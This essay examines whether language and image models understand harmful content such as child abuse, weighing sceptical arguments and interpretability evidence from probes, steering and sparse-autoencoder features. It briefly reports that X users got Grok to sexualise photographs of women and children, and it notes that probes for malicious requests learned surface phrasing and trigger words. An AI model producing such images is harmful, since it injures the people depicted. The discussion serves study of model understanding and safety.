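# Do AI models understand harmful content? The argument that they only generate statistical patterns, and its limits

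## What the question means and how the models work

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Image generators, many of them diffusion models, turn written descriptions into pictures. These systems can produce harmful material, including sexualised images of children, and companies try to make them refuse. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and journalists disagree about whether a system that produces such material, or refuses to, has any understanding of it.

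The dispute reached a wide audience in January 2026. Users of the social network X had got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and children, and several news outlets then reported that Grok had apologised. Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, objected that it had not. A user had prompted the chatbot for text about the incident, and it produced words that resembled an apology, because language models predict likely words. Molloy was criticising xAI, whose only answer to the press had been an automatic reply.

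### Three claims in one argument

Sceptics often make their case in a single sentence, such as "it has no idea what abuse is, it has no morals, it just puts words together", which combines three claims.

The concept claim is that models have no concept of harm. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who reject this view, describe it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* as the position that models match statistical patterns of words without any grasp of the concepts, facts and principles behind those patterns. The morality claim is that models have no sense of right and wrong. Common Sense Media's *Generative AI Chatbots* says this almost word for word. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* cites the Oxford legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who says that what looks like moral reasoning in a chatbot is the most plausible continuation of a prompt. The recombination claim is about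 how models produce text. Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, describes text generators as programs that excel at finding, matching and combining data. After "thank", such a program calculates that "you" is by far the most probable next word and generates it.

The recombination claim usually serves as the reason for the other two. Nobody in the dispute denies that engineers train language models to predict text, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that this training objective tells us little about what a model computes to make its predictions. If predicting text well turned out to require internal states that pick out harm under many descriptions, the model would be producing likely continuations and would also have a concept of harm, in a modest sense of the word. The "only" in "only recombines" is therefore a claim about what the model computes internally,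 which no one can settle by pointing to how engineers trained it.

Having a concept also doesn't make someone moral. A fraudster, for example, understands trust very well. Likewise, a model could register that a request concerns harm to a child and predict what would follow from it without being any more moral. Evidence against the concept claim therefore does little to weaken the morality claim.

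### Five senses of "understand"

Someone who denies that a model understands child abuse may be denying any of five things. The least demanding is the ability to tell descriptions of abuse from descriptions of other things, reliably and across different wordings. The second, slightly more demanding, is the ability to draw inferences, such as concluding that a child is in danger from a text that never mentions danger. On one philosophical account, having a concept amounts to roughly these two abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts calls this the abilities view and gives the example of the concept CAT, which might consist in being able to discriminate cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. But the view concerns abilities peculiar to cognitive agents, so a sceptic can accept that a model does all this sorting and inferring and still deny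 that it is a cognitive agent.

A further requirement for understanding is that words refer to things in the world. People who use the word "child" are talking about children, but a program trained only on text may have only the word's relations to other words. The missing link between words and the world is called grounding. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) treats this as the tractable part of the whole question. He narrows "understanding" to what words and sentences mean in a model, and uses the classical theories of meaning developed by Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell.

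A small experiment by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), illustrates what text alone may leave out. Ullman gave GPT-3.5, an older model, a standard puzzle about false belief, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and the model must say what that person thinks is inside. The model correctly answered chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model often still gave that answer. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared once the prompt spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that the errors came more from a gap in the model's picture of the physical world than from a failure to reason about beliefs. Many current models take in images and sound as well as text, so it is no longer true that all models have seen only words, but it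 remains an open question whether images fill that gap.

The last two senses are having relevant experience and caring. Someone who understands abuse in the experiential sense knows something of what fear, pain or betrayal are like. Someone who understands it in the caring sense is a person to whom the child's suffering matters. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, denies that chatbots have either kind of understanding when she writes that they "don't think, feel, regret things, or take responsibility". But many people who work to protect children care a great deal about abuse without having been abused themselves. Showing that models lack the experience would therefore not by itself show that nothing could matter to them. Even if nothing does matter to them, that does not affect their ability to sort cases and draw inferences.

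### From text to the next word

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model's task is then to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Probability theory lets it build up the probability of a whole text from such steps:

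P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". The model writes by sampling a token from its probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating these steps.

Older programs estimated these probabilities by counting. An n-gram model tallies how often each word follows the previous few in a body of text, and it comes as close as any real system to pure recombination. But counting soon fails as sequences get longer. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, sequences of ten words, and almost none of them have ever occurred. Schüle explains that this is why n-gram models typically look back only about three words. A neural network learns a function instead of a table of counts, and the function gives probabilities even for sequences that never appeared in the training text.

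Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention draws in information from earlier tokens. For example, the list for "bat" may start with traces of both animals and sport, and lose the animal traces if "baseball" came earlier. A second component then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

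Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights on enormous quantities of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Schüle's examples show the range of predictions this rewards: "mat" after "the cat sat on the", "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, and "loutre de mer" after a request to translate "sea otter" into French.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, including a harmful request. Companies then post-train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also have people rate its outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A model acquires most of its tendency to refuse during post-training. Whether it refuses is therefore poor evidence about the concepts it has. A model may register that a request is harmful and still comply, or it may decline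 a harmless request because of a suspicious word. Schüle holds that post-training mainly controls output and leaves a model's internal representation of language much as it was. His evidence is that earlier GPT models handled meaning about as well before companies introduced such training. He acknowledges that other philosophers disagree.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

The lists of numbers inside the network are its hidden states. Each layer takes the list for a token from the layer below and adds something to it:

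new state = old state + attention's contribution + the second component's contribution

In a real model, each list has thousands of numbers and corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think that models store properties as directions in this space. If they are right, the further a point lies in the "furry" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as involving fur. This idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, has a good deal of support but has not been proven.

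Researchers train a probe to find out what a hidden state contains. They run many sentences through the model, collect the hidden states, label each one (harmful or harmless, for instance) and fit a simple classifier to the labelled states. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, follow common practice and mostly use the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, because attention has by then gathered information from the whole prompt.

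Suppose a model's hidden states hold just two numbers, and that they average (4, 1) for harmful sentences and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), the direction for harm. A probe scores a sentence by multiplying each number in its hidden state by the number in the same place in the direction, then adding the results. The harmful average scores 4 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 16 and the harmless average scores 0, so the natural dividing line is 8. A new sentence with the state (3, 5) scores 3 × 4 + 5 × 0 = 12, so the probe classes it as harmful. The 5 makes no difference because the direction has a zero in that place.

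The probe that seems to detect harm may be detecting something else that the harmful sentences share. For example, if every harmful sentence in the training set began with "How do I" and none of the harmless ones did, the first number might track that phrasing.

| Sentence | First number, if it tracks harm | First number, if it tracks phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, begins "How do I" | 4 | 4 |
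| Harmless, begins otherwise | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, begins otherwise | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless, begins "How do I" | 0 | 4 |

The training set contains only sentences like those in the top two rows, where the columns agree. The probe would be right every time whether it had learned harm or phrasing, and more data of the same kind would not help. Only sentences like those in the bottom two rows can show which it learned, and researchers have to write them on purpose. Wang and colleagues found this problem in real probes for malicious requests, which had learned phrasing and trigger words and failed on new data.

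### Steering and features

A probe also can't show whether a model uses the information it finds in a hidden state. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden state while the model is running and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the two-number model, adding (4, 0) to a harmless sentence at (0, 1) moves it to (4, 1), where the average harmful sentence lies. If the direction stands for harm and the model relies on it, an assistant should start to warn or decline even though the request is innocent. If it stands for "How do I" phrasing, we would expect a different change, perhaps an answer in the form of instructions.

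Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that researchers train to reproduce a language model's hidden states through a very wide middle layer, with a penalty that keeps most of that layer at or near zero for any given text. The few units that become active often respond to one recognisable thing each, and researchers call them features. Researchers use this method instead of reading neurons directly because a model appears to pack many more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, by letting their directions overlap slightly, so that a single neuron takes part in many features and is hard to interpret on its own.

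Beckmann and Queloz retell the best-known case, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, which was evidence against it being a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

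A feature for a bridge is very different from a concept of cruelty, but researchers can apply the same checks in the same order. They can test whether an internal state responds to cruelty under many descriptions, whether it stays inactive for similar things, and whether changing it changes the model's behaviour. However, features from a sparse autoencoder sometimes fail on new data, split one idea into several, or reflect a statistical artefact. A researcher who names a feature after reading the texts that activate it can also name it wrongly.

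### How a diffusion model follows a description

Diffusion image generators are trained differently. The computer adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate what the noise was. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it, repeatedly, until an image is left.

Without a description, this process would produce some plausible picture. A text encoder, which is a language network, converts the user's description into lists of numbers, and the image network receives those lists as an extra input at every step. According to a paper on deepfakes from the Colorado General Assembly, the model also uses the user's text in choosing which patterns to detect and remove. Because the network trained on pictures with captions, the description pulls each step towards the sort of image that went with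 similar words. The network can also combine ideas that appear together in few training pictures, such as a teapot and moss. The image network has hidden states of its own, so researchers can probe and steer it in much the same way as a language model.

### What the concept of child abuse involves

Testing whether a model has a concept of child abuse requires a definition of child abuse. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines child maltreatment as abuse and neglect of people under 18, within a relationship of responsibility, trust or power, that results in actual or potential harm to their health, survival, development or dignity. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, quoted in Murray (2019), covers violence, injury, neglect and exploitation, and explicitly includes sexual abuse.

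These definitions and the wider literature share four ideas. A child depends on others, and the abuser is often someone the child depends on. A child cannot give true consent to sexual acts with an adult, so compliance, or even apparent willingness, does not make them acceptable. The abuser exploits the child's weaker position for gratification, money or something else. The child suffers injury, or the risk of it, which need not be physical or visible. Not every case has all four, since neglect can cause severe harm without anyone exploiting the child. Experts also disagree about borderline cases, so it would be unfair to fail an AI model on those. Mathews and Collin-Vézina (2017), in *Child Sexual Abuse*, note that researchers and policy bodies have recognised the problem of defining child sexual abuse since the 1970s, and that differing definitions cause problems in research, law and prevention.

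What matters for testing is that these are facts about relationships, capacities and effects. None of them is a word. A doctor's examination and an assault may share much of their vocabulary, and a case of neglect may consist entirely of things that nobody did. A system that responds only to typical words will go wrong in predictable places, and a four-part test can look for it there:

1. The system recognises abuse in a description that avoids the usual words. A report about a child who goes without food or treatment need not contain "abuse", "harm" or any violent verb.
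2. It does not mistake a medical record or a survivor's testimony for abuse. Such texts are full of the usual words, and they describe abuse, but writing them is a way of treating or disclosing it. The system has to separate what a text is about from what the text does.
3. It infers consequences that the description leaves out. WHO points out that maltreatment is often hidden and that only a fraction of victims ever get help from official services; a system with the concept should not take a child's silence as a sign that all is well.
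4. It can say why abuse is wrong, by reference to the child's dependence, the missing consent, the exploitation or the injury, and it picks the reasons that fit the case at hand.

The first two parts concern telling cases apart and the other two concern inference. A perfect score would leave reference, experience and caring open.

Good answers to familiar questions are not enough to show that a model understands a concept. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots as sources for patient education*, child psychiatrists and a paediatric psychologist scored answers to eight questions on child abuse. The answers came from ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the US child-trauma network that had supplied the questions. Together, the 32 answers rated as good quality on a standard scale for health information. This is weak evidence that the models understand the concept of child abuse, because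 guidance on exactly such questions is widely available online and a model could have more or less memorised the answers.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with the false-belief puzzles, many of which had probably been in the models' training data. One remedy was to have an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new puzzles. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Another remedy is to change a single fact that should reverse the answer, as in Ullman's transparent bag puzzle. For child abuse, the test could use newly written pairs of cases with nearly identical wording that differ only in the relationship, the purpose or the effect on the child. A system that relies on vocabulary should treat both cases in a pair alike.

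## The view that models only recombine symbols

Sceptics about machine understanding seldom base their case on test scores. In the most discussed argument of this kind, the philosopher John Searle imagined a machine that gave perfect answers and still denied that it understood any of them. Other sceptics argue from the way engineers train models, from the lack of a body and a social life, or from the mistakes that models make. Popular versions of the view treat these four arguments as one, but they have different weaknesses, which the word "abuse" illustrates.

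### The argument from training

The slogan "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that warned about ever larger models such as GPT-3. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, drew a broader conclusion in 2023. He wrote that because models join symbols according to how likely they are to occur together, they lack basic capacities for "intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology" (roughly, sharing a world with others, meaning something by words, and knowing what exists).

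Applied to abuse, the argument runs:

1. Engineers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system that learns only to predict the next token learns only which tokens tend to occur together.
3. Knowing which words tend to occur with "abuse" does not amount to having the concept of abuse.
4. So a language model does not have the concept of abuse.

Step 2 is the weak step because, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, we can infer little from a training objective about the mechanism that meets it. If engineers train a large network to complete sums of two two-digit numbers, it could store all the answers, since there are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 such sums. For ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10¹⁹, far more than any network could store. A network that reliably completes new ones must have learned some way of adding, although its training objective was the same.

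Keller and Eisenmann make the point with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also cite a study in which researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' trace of its internal features showed it getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although it could have produced "Austin" just because the word often appears near "Dallas". Keller and Eisenmann acknowledge that such traces work only for some prompts, but one clear case is enough to refute a claim about what prediction must involve.

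Two social work case files might both mention an empty fridge and a seven-year-old looking after a baby. In one family, the parents have gone away for the week. In the other, they have lost their jobs and are skipping meals so that the children can eat. The files share most of their vocabulary but have different conclusions. Training reinforces whatever helps a model predict each file's conclusion, whether that is something like a concept of neglect or just a larger stock of word associations. The reply therefore defeats the argument but doesn't show that any model has the concept.

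Step 1 is also out of date as a description of chatbots. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them and correct them. Developers train these models further by rewarding good chains of steps or answers that a program can check. Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but should now be dropped, partly because people who believe it may underestimate what the systems can do and the risks of using them. They don't claim that reasoning models understand in a demanding sense, and they think the models still lack grounding and common sense. A defender of the metaphor could answer that a chain of steps is only more text from the same process, but if "recombining" covers any computation that ends in text, calling a model a recombiner no longer implies any limit on what it can do.

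In slides about the parrot paper, Bender gives a better reason for the words "without any reference to meaning". She cites her earlier work for the claim that models trained only on linguistic form have no access to meaning. This claim is about what text contains, so it would hold however sophisticated the model's mechanism was.

### The argument from form to meaning

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work at Yale by Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't state this.

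Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some characters to others by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters. Unknown to him, these are stories and questions, and the characters he passes back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't either, because it has nothing he lacks. If the story were about a girl whose parents leave her alone for days without food, he might pass back the characters for "she is being neglected" without knowing that the story was about a child.

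Searle later put this as a short proof, laid out in *Searle*, a set of university course notes from SIUE. Its premises are that programs are purely formal (syntactic), that minds have contents (semantics), and that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, since the same formal system admits endlessly many interpretations. The conclusion is that no program is enough for a mind. The argument also applies to neural networks, even though nobody writes a rule book for them, because running a network is arithmetic that a very patient person could do on paper. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) confirms that Searle meant to include neural networks as well as programs with written rules.

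Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system, including its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer relies heavily on trusting the man's own sense of whether he understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole, who supposes that each of his neurons is conscious. If all of them thought only in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that Cole fails to understand English, so what the parts of a system understand may be a poor guide to what the whole system understands.

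Searle didn't think that only humans could understand. He held that brains are machines that produce understanding through their physical causal powers, which other materials might or might not share. But he denied that running a program could be enough. His argument is hard to use in a dispute about child abuse and chatbots because he concedes that the machine might sort every case correctly and draw every inference, so nothing a researcher finds in a model's answers could count against him. He denies that the machine has something further, which by 2010 he was describing as consciousness and intentionality (the "aboutness" of thoughts). According to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument doesn't directly support that restatement.

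Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, recast Searle's objection as a problem that might be solved. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters and never to the things the words stand for. Code-breakers can do something similar with ancient languages, but only because they already speak a language and know the world. Learning Chinese as a first language from that dictionary would be impossible. A program that had only a dictionary would have the same problem with "abuse". It would follow the definitions from "abuse" to "cruel treatment", from "cruel" to "causing suffering", and from there to "pain", but would never connect any of these words to a child who is hurt.

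Harnad proposed connecting the simplest words to perception, so that words would not be defined only by other words. A system would first form copies of what reaches its senses, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn the features that all horses share and other animals lack, and attach the word "horse" to those. More abstract words could be built from simple ones. "Abuse" would have to be built this way, because no single look or sound is common to all abuse.

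Harnad's argument was only about systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks were not symbol systems, and he proposed them as the part that would learn the shared features. Being neural networks may not exempt language models from his problem, because they learn from writing, while the networks he had in mind would learn from the senses. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the objection for language models and treats text itself as ungrounded, just as symbols are.

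Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the argument its modern form. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. When a girl tells her teacher "I don't want to go to my uncle's", she may be complaining about a dull afternoon or trying to disclose abuse. The teacher has to work out the intent from what she knows of the child.

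Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages by an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar-sounding messages. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, since it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears and sticks. They gave the same plea to GPT-2, a small predecessor of ChatGPT,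 and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Their reasoning, with "abuse" put in, is:

1. A language model learns from linguistic form alone.
2. The meaning of "abuse" is a relation between the word and something outside language, such as what people intend by it or the acts it refers to.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn what "abuse" means.

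Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make a testable prediction, that a system without grounding will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Chatbots now give more sensible advice about bears and sticks than GPT-2 did. They have also read far more than the octopus, which had only two people's messages, while a modern model's training text includes survival manuals. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and no one can memorise a reply to each. But the ten-digit sums show that a network can handle new cases without memorising replies, so good advice about bears weakens the prediction. It does not affect steps 2 and 3, because a system might give good advice even if its words refer to nothing for it.

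The deeper dispute is about step 2. On some theories, a word's meaning is its role in inference, and text contains a great deal of information about such roles. Writers on child abuse, for example, explain in detail how it relates to dependence, consent, exploitation and injury. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They answer that links between words are only a deeper kind of syntax, and that an account of meaning has to respect the fact that people use language to convey something. Both sides can be right about different things, since a system that had mastered all those relations could work out that an unfed child is in danger and might still have nothing that connects the word "child" with children.

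Step 1 has also become less true. Bender and Koller grant that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, human-labelled examples, or code paired with tests. Many current models train on images, and people rate the answers of nearly all chatbots. A rater who marks down an answer because it would help someone hurt a child gives the model evidence of what people want, which the text of the answer doesn't contain. This evidence is weak, and it is more directly about the rater's approval than about the child.

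### The argument from a body and a social life

Bender and Koller conclude from studies of children that learning a language requires joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from recordings. Toddlers learned a label from someone looking at the object with them, but not from someone speaking from behind a screen.

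For a word like "abuse" the argument could go as follows:

1. People learn what "hurt", "trust" and "child" mean by feeling, acting and sharing attention with others, and they build their understanding of "abuse" on those words.
2. There is no other way to learn what such words mean.
3. Language models have no bodies and share no life with anyone.
4. So they do not know what "abuse" means.

The studies are good evidence for step 1 but have little bearing on step 2. They compare ways of teaching infants, who hear a tiny fraction of the language that a model is trained on. An infant's failure to learn from television is weak evidence of what a very different learner could learn from millions of books. Bender and Koller write that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form when children don't, which is a reasonable starting assumption but not proof that machines can't.

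Sceptics also disagree about what would give a model understanding. Harnad would ground words through the senses. Searle had already rejected that idea when researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. He replied that the man in the room would receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, and understand no more than before. If Searle is right, a body makes no difference, and the argument from embodiment reduces to his own. A model that trains on pictures has begun to ground "child" and "bruise" if Harnad is right, but it would not have got far with "abuse", since a photograph of an adult holding down a crying child may show an assault or a vaccination. The two differ in relationship and purpose, which a caption or a case file conveys better than the picture does.

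The social half of the argument is stronger for "abuse" than for most words. We learn what abuse is partly by depending on adults ourselves, and a model has never depended on anyone in that way. This doesn't settle whether the gap is in the model's concept of abuse or only in its feeling and concern.

### The argument from errors

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that systems like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain. They thought the deepest flaw of these systems was their inability to grasp what could and could not be the case. Kempt and Lavie report a similar view from the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who hold that people reason from causal theories of the world. Felin and Holweg argue that a system without such theories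 will confuse cases that look alike but work differently.

Bender and Koller cite two experiments that show this kind of confusion in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the first, BERT did surprisingly well at choosing the assumption that an argument needs. Its performance fell to chance when researchers added versions of each problem with one part negated, so that individual words no longer gave away the answer. In the second, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned to answer yes when the sentences used the same words, and it scored well below chance on problems designed to defeat that shortcut. A system that used the same shortcut might conclude that "the father reported the teacher" follows from "the teacher reported the father", which would be a serious error in a child-protection case.

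The argument that sceptics draw from such results is:

1. Anyone who has the concept of abuse can tell it from things that merely share its vocabulary.
2. Language models sometimes fail to do so.
3. So language models do not have the concept of abuse.

Step 1 is too strong. Keller and Eisenmann object that it treats a mental capacity as something one either has at a human level or lacks entirely. Capacities come in degrees and vary among people. A newly qualified teacher may recognise a beating as abuse but miss emotional abuse, and we would say she has an incomplete concept of abuse, not that she has none.

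But the reply doesn't excuse every error. A model with a patchy concept should do worse on unusual cases but still do better than guessing when the vocabulary is misleading, whereas a model with only a word list should fall to chance or below once the words stop being informative, as BERT did. Errors are therefore useful evidence about the model that made them, especially when researchers chose cases that distinguish the two explanations. They can't support a conclusion about all language models, since a later model may not make them.

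Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also regard morality as part of real intelligence. They reproduced an exchange in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to change the climate of Mars so that people could live there. The chatbot gave considerations on both sides and said it had no moral beliefs of its own. When pressed, it attributed its lack of a moral view to being a machine-learning model. Chomsky and his co-authors called this moral indifference and compared it to the "banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for wrongdoing by people who do not think about what they are doing.

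The exchange is poor evidence that ChatGPT lacked moral concepts, since it had just listed relevant considerations. It isn't strong evidence of indifference either. According to the essay, programmers had restricted the system from taking sides on controversial matters. The same company could have trained it to express firm convictions, which would have been no better as evidence of concern. Chomsky and his co-authors are more convincing when they make the general point that a system can discuss an ethical question fluently without being committed to anything, but that point supports only their claim about morality.

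### What survives

Recent statements of the view put more emphasis on the reader's role. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a blog post from May 2026, Bender explains that the phrase was an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text, and she denies ever calling "AI" a stochastic parrot. She now also uses the term "synthetic text extruding machine". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture from February 2026, she lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people. In her earlier slides on the parrot paper, she described the coherence of machine text as "in the eye of the beholder".

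In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the same tendency linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. Until recently only people could keep up a long and varied conversation, so it was safe to infer a mind from one. Language models can now do it too, which makes the inference unsafe, but the impression of a mind persists even in users who know they are talking to a program. This is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's eloquence about child abuse, but not to conclude that there is no understanding behind it. Freire and colleagues say that some attributions of mental capacities to machines may be correct.

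The argument from form to meaning is the most defensible, provided its defenders drop the prediction that ungrounded systems will fail practical tests. It supports the concept claim, but only in the sense of "understand" that requires words to refer to things. Someone who accepts it can still hold that a model distinguishes abuse from treatment and works out that a child is in danger. The argument does not support the recombination claim, because an ungrounded network could still contain elaborate machinery for reasoning about abuse, and it has no bearing on the morality claim. Its support for the concept claim is also weaker when a model has learned from pictures and human ratings as well as text. Bender and Koller allow that such a model could learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what people intend. Only research on particular models can establish how far they do so for "abuse".

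## The view that models form concepts

Researchers who think that language models have concepts usually cite evidence from inside particular models. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a long-standing philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects connect, which Wittgenstein called "seeing connections". On this account, a system that connects an unfed child with an untreated wound, because both are cases of neglect, has understood something that a list of words leaves out. This kind of understanding does not require experience or concern.

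### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. The lowest, conceptual understanding, connects the different appearances of one thing. They quote Mitchell and Krakauer, who in 2023 called concepts "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition", and they argue that features play a similar role in a model. One feature for eyes became active for inputs that have no words in common: descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in ":)" and code that draws eyes on a screen. A more abstract feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

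Training produces such features without anyone programming them, because telling two kinds of context apart often helps a model predict what comes next. Models don't learn distinctions that never help with prediction, so a model will learn to separate neglect from poverty only as far as the difference affects what people write next.

The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, consists in connecting concepts into facts. A model that has features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for San Francisco still has to learn that the bridge is there. The second component of each transformer layer does most of this work. In an idealised example, its weights respond to the bridge direction in a hidden state by adding several others:

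0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

Later layers can then use whichever of these fits the sentence. Researchers have intervened on this component in experiments, and the results support the general account, although real features are rarely arranged so neatly.

Principled understanding, the highest tier, means grasping a rule that ties many facts together. The example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers on the clock face, 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. The training data contained examples of such sums but not the rule. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones, as a system that memorises would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly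 100%.

The researchers worked out the new method from the network's weights. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through the 113 numbers. It adds two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer always scores 1, the maximum, whether or not the sum has wrapped round. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. With k = 10, 14 would score only 0.85, but some numbers further away would score highly. The network therefore combines the scores for five different values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

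The network went from storing answers to computing them while its objective stayed the same, which the argument from training rules out. It did so only because the researchers also penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a table of answers. It was also a toy network with a single task, and arithmetic, unlike abuse, has an exact rule to discover. The nearest equivalent for abuse would be a mechanism that links a beating with a withheld meal through the child's dependence on the person responsible.

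### When an internal state represents something

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. Such a feature might only correlate with the topic, without representing the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz discuss five conditions that a state should meet to count as a representation of the bridge, and they apply them to this feature.

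| Condition | Evidence from the Golden Gate feature |
|---|---|
| It responds to the thing in its many guises | It became active for "the colored bridge in SF", for descriptions in several languages and for pictures |
| It responds most strongly to that thing alone | It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present |
| It causes relevant behaviour | When researchers amplified it, the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge |
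| The model exploits it to succeed at a task | The amplification is indirect evidence |
| It can be misapplied | The amplified model applied the bridge's description to itself |

In the steering experiment, amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature led the model to describe itself as the bridge. Without the amplification, the model answered the same question by saying it had no physical form. Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model for a time, under the name Golden Gate Claude.

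This is good evidence for the third condition. Beckmann and Queloz think it also supports the fourth, but it is weaker evidence for that, because the researchers pushed the feature far beyond any value it reaches in ordinary use. The result therefore may not show what the feature normally does. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model starts to get questions about the bridge wrong.

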